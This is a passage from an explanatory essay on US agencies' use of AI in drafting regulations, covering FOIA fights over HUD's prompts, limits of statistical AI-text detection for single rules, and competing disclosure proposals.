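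The requests have still revealed a good deal, including the SweetREX slides and the GSA's guide to reviewing policies. FedScoop's *Lawsuit seeks agency details on AI’s role in Trump’s deregulation push* describes an email in which the GSA told other agencies that it had rescinded or revised more than 36 policies, eliminating or revising 100,286 words of regulation, and invited them to do the same. This does not show how many of those words AI had selected.

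Even a useful document can leave the role of AI unclear. In the guide he sent to HUD staff, Scott Langmack attributed the proposed deletions to "the system". Democracy Forward inferred that this system involved AI, partly because HUD had released the guide in response to a request about AI. The inference is sensible, and the slides support it, but someone who saw only the guide could reasonably have thought Langmack meant an ordinary database.

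Democracy Forward has sent dozens of requests to more than 15 agencies and was still waiting for a meaningful response to most of them when it last summarised the results. The agencies that have released documents may therefore use AI more than the rest, or may be more open.

### Whether an agency can keep its prompts secret

HUD withheld its documents on DOGE's use of AI partly by citing the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold internal discussions that precede a decision so that officials can speak frankly. According to Harper's *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*, HUD claimed that the privilege covers AI prompts and "deliberative AI input". For some documents, HUD also cited a separate privilege for the President's communications.

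Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, objects that HUD had no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for applying the deliberative process privilege to prompts. She adds that agencies may release deliberative records even when the privilege applies. In the standfirst to *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* (Elliott, 2026), WIRED claimed that HUD had cited "a privilege that doesn't exist". This is a slight overstatement, since the privilege does exist and the dispute is about whether it covers prompts.

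Whether a prompt has to be disclosed should probably depend on what it says. Suppose a lawyer types, "I'm worried that our case for this exemption is weak. What would a court say?" This is much like a confidential note to a colleague, and lawyers might stop asking such questions if opponents could read them later.

A standing prompt that defines which regulations to flag is more like an instruction manual. US courts have generally not let agencies use this privilege to withhold rules they actually apply to the public. HUD could reply that SweetREX only made recommendations, so the prompts came before any decision by officials. But if SweetREX sorts more than a thousand sections using one set of instructions, and staff treat the results as the default, the public has a strong interest in seeing those instructions. Releasing the standing prompts would also show which slants officials had requested,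 without exposing what any individual employee had typed.

### Why a challenger may never find out

Bridget Dooling, the administrative law scholar at Ohio State, argues that these gaps could prevent courts from policing the use of AI in rulemaking. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) gives the abstract of her forthcoming paper. Her argument runs roughly like this:

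1. To challenge a rule because the agency used AI improperly, a litigant needs to know that the agency used AI to write that rule.
2. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings.
3. Readers can't reliably recognise AI-generated text.
4. Courts presume that officials did their work properly unless somebody produces evidence that they didn't.

The last step makes the others much more serious. Courts normally review a rule using the record that the agency compiles. A litigant who wants to look beyond that record usually needs strong evidence of misconduct, and without the prompts and drafts there may be none. Unlike the plaintiffs in the humanities grants case, someone challenging an ordinary safety rule might have only a suspiciously smooth preamble as evidence.

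Dooling accepts that the public has never known which staff wrote a regulation or whether an outside group supplied the wording. In her view, this was tolerable as long as people could assume that agencies controlled their own drafting. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI "undermines it completely".

Dooling's "completely" is too strong. If an official decides every threshold and exemption before asking for a draft, the agency still controls the policy, even if the official never writes a sentence. A court can also strike down a badly reasoned rule without knowing who wrote the reasons. But Dooling is right about the cases where authorship matters most, such as when a rule's preamble gives plausible reasons for a choice that no official considered. Those reasons would pass review, and a litigant would have no grounds for asking whether anyone at the agency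 had them in mind.

Knowing that a person approved the text doesn't fully reassure Dooling. In an earlier essay, she puts AI systems in the same category as outside interests and compares signing off on their work to accepting something "good enough for government work". She thinks people should make policy decisions with help from algorithms.

Agencies also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. According to an essay on Notice & Comment, a judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons may be more likely to reject the rule on learning that AI helped develop them, even if the use of AI would not be enough by itself. A careful agency that discloses its use of AI could then fare worse in court than a careless one that doesn't. Rosário reasoned similarly when he hid ChatGPT's role from the council until his law had taken effect. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be rare, particularly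 for the rules that people most want to challenge.

### Estimating how much text models wrote

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of documents came from language models without deciding which documents those were. Models use some words more often than people do, and a collection that mixes both kinds of writing should fall somewhere in between. For each word,

observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in model text

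where α is the share of the collection that models wrote. The human frequencies come from documents written before chatbots became common in late 2022. To get the model frequencies, researchers have a model write or revise documents of the same kind.

Suppose the word "underscore" appears in 1 percent of sentences written by officials and 6 percent of sentences written by a model. If it appears in 1.5 percent of the sentences in this year's press releases, then α, the estimated share of sentences written by a model, is (1.5 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1), or 10 percent. One word can become fashionable for unrelated reasons, so researchers use many words and find the value of α that makes the whole collection of press releases most probable.

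Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They estimated that by late 2024 models had written or substantially modified nearly 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases and about 18 percent of the text in consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

These estimates are good evidence of widespread use, but press releases are much less formal than laws. Models could have written a larger share of regulatory preambles, which are long and tedious to write, or a smaller share, because lawyers check them more carefully. The figures also predate the Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini.

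A share of 14 percent also doesn't measure how people used the models. It could mean that a model wrote one entire press release in seven, or that it rewrote about a seventh of every release. An official who asks a model to polish a finished text may leave as many words typical of models in it as one who asks the model what the text should say. The difference between these two uses matters far more than the total share in determining who chose a law's aims.

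Researchers could apply the method to the Federal Register by comparing each agency's preambles from before 2023 with its latest ones. A sharp rise at the Department of Transportation after December 2025, with no similar rise elsewhere, would suggest that the Gemini plan had gone ahead. They would have to allow for changes of administration, because new political appointees also bring new vocabulary. They would also need sample text from the model the agency used, since the words that indicated ChatGPT use in 2023 may not indicate Gemini use in 2026.

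### Why this doesn't work for a single law

The method works on large collections because chance variations and individual habits largely average out, which they don't in a single document. In the example above, officials use "underscore" in 1 percent of sentences, so a rule of 200 sentences by a human author would contain it about twice. If the author happens to use it four times, the formula gives a model share of 20 percent. Each extra use adds 10 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points in a collection of 10,000 sentences.

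Checking a text for many words typical of language models works better than checking for one, but a person who likes one of those words may like several. Editing also makes detection harder. The drafting section in Porto Alegre rewrote parts of ChatGPT's articles to fit the council's style, and DOT's staff would presumably edit Gemini's drafts. Statutes also contain so many standard phrases that a human draft and a model's draft may share most of their wording.

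The most consequential clauses are often the shortest. A change from "shall" to "may" provides no statistical evidence of model use, and a 10-sentence clause on the burden of proof provides very little. At the same frequencies, "underscore" would appear at least once in about 10 percent of human clauses of that length and 46 percent of model clauses, so most clauses of either kind wouldn't contain it.

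Even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many rules written without a model. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 rules, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 rules correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of its flags would be false. That error rate might be acceptable for deciding which agencies to question, but a court should not treat a flag as proof that a particular agency used a model.

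Undisclosed use sometimes leaves better evidence, such as an invented citation or the marker that an OpenAI tool left in the web links of the White House health report. These traces expose careless users, but an official who checks the citations and deletes the marker leaves neither, even if the model chose every threshold in the rule.

The same problem affects public comments. Skerry cites a case in which Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. Even a perfect detector of AI text could not distinguish a resident who used a chatbot to express a real opinion from a campaign that invented residents. Investigators would learn more by asking some of the people named whether they had sent a comment than by analysing the prose.

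### Proposals for disclosure

Since detection is unreliable, most proposals would require or press agencies to disclose their use of models. The proposals differ mainly in how much an agency would have to reveal.

| Proposal | What the public would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A statement in each rule | That the agency used a model, and perhaps for what | Easy to reduce to a stock phrase |
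| Publication of prompts and drafts | Which choices officials requested and which the model added | Confidentiality, and the work of checking the records |
| Questions through public comments | The agency's answers about one rule | The agency may answer vaguely |
| Public evaluations of each tool | How its results compare with people's work | Nothing about any particular rule |

Public Citizen opposes any use of AI by agencies in rulemaking, but since agencies use it anyway, Skerry recommends ways to limit the harm. Skerry wants agencies to disclose when and how they use AI and which system they use, explain in plain language how it affects the public, and put a clear notice on any document that AI wholly or partly produced. The recommendations also include publishing evaluations that compare AI systems with human alternatives, and giving people who think an AI-assisted decision has harmed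 them a way to complain.

Ascher proposes using public comments on proposed rules to ask whether the agency used AI and, if so, how. Anyone can submit a comment, so this needs no new law. His organisation, Governing for Impact, did this in 2025 for an OPM proposal on the employment status of federal staff. Its 11 questions covered the product and its training data, the prompts and outputs, what staff did with the outputs, how they checked them, and whether anyone outside the agency had used AI on the rule.

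Ascher thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure. That is weaker than a duty to disclose, because the agency could respond by explaining why it refuses. But the refusal would appear in the record, where a court could consider it. A false denial would be risky, since a leak or records request might later expose it. The approach can't be used for bills, or for rules that an agency issues without taking comments.

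Of the 11 questions, those about prompts and outputs would reveal the most about where a rule's aims came from, but an agency would have to keep the whole conversation. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* notes that a model may gradually start treating a user's earlier premises as established facts. The last prompt might then look neutral even if the official had complained about red tape 20 messages earlier.

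The Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act (H.R. 67), a pending bill that Skerry discusses, would build AI into agencies' reviews of existing rules and add it to their tools for assessing mass comments. Public Citizen opposes the bill because it expects the reviews to focus on reducing burdens on business. Disclosure is not the bill's purpose, but if Congress does encourage agencies to use AI this way, it would be natural for the same bill to require them to name the rules that result.

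### Cost, confidentiality and labels that mean nothing

Software can save prompts automatically, but publishing them takes more work. If 20 people each send a model 50 messages about a rule, someone has to check 1,000 messages for trade secrets, personal data and legal advice. That could easily use up the time the model saved. An agency could reduce the work by publishing only its standing instructions, the request that led to the first draft, and the draft itself.

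Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing everything than to publishing this shorter set. Officials need to be able to explore bad ideas in private, including with a chatbot. If every exploratory question became public, cautious staff might switch from the approved tool to personal accounts, leaving the agency with no record. The request for a first draft is less sensitive because it mostly describes what the agency then proposes in public.

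Once nearly every official uses a model for something, a label saying "AI assisted in preparing this document" will appear on nearly every document, and readers will ignore it. The label also wouldn't show whether a model corrected a comma or chose who gets a licence. If labels damage an agency's credibility in court, staff may stop using models for harmless tasks, or use them without disclosing it.

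A more specific statement could avoid much of this. An agency could leave out the use of models for spelling and formatting, and disclose only whether a model proposed any definition, threshold, default, exemption or penalty that remains in the text, and whether one filtered the comments that staff read. For the battery scheme, the agency might state that a model proposed the burden of proof and that the licensing director adopted it after considering the opposite rule. Commenters would then know which clause to examine and whom to ask about it.

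Even then, an official who never realised that the draft had settled the burden of proof can't list that choice in a statement. Saved copies of the request and the first draft would let someone else find it later, so both would be worth keeping even when the agency has nothing to declare.
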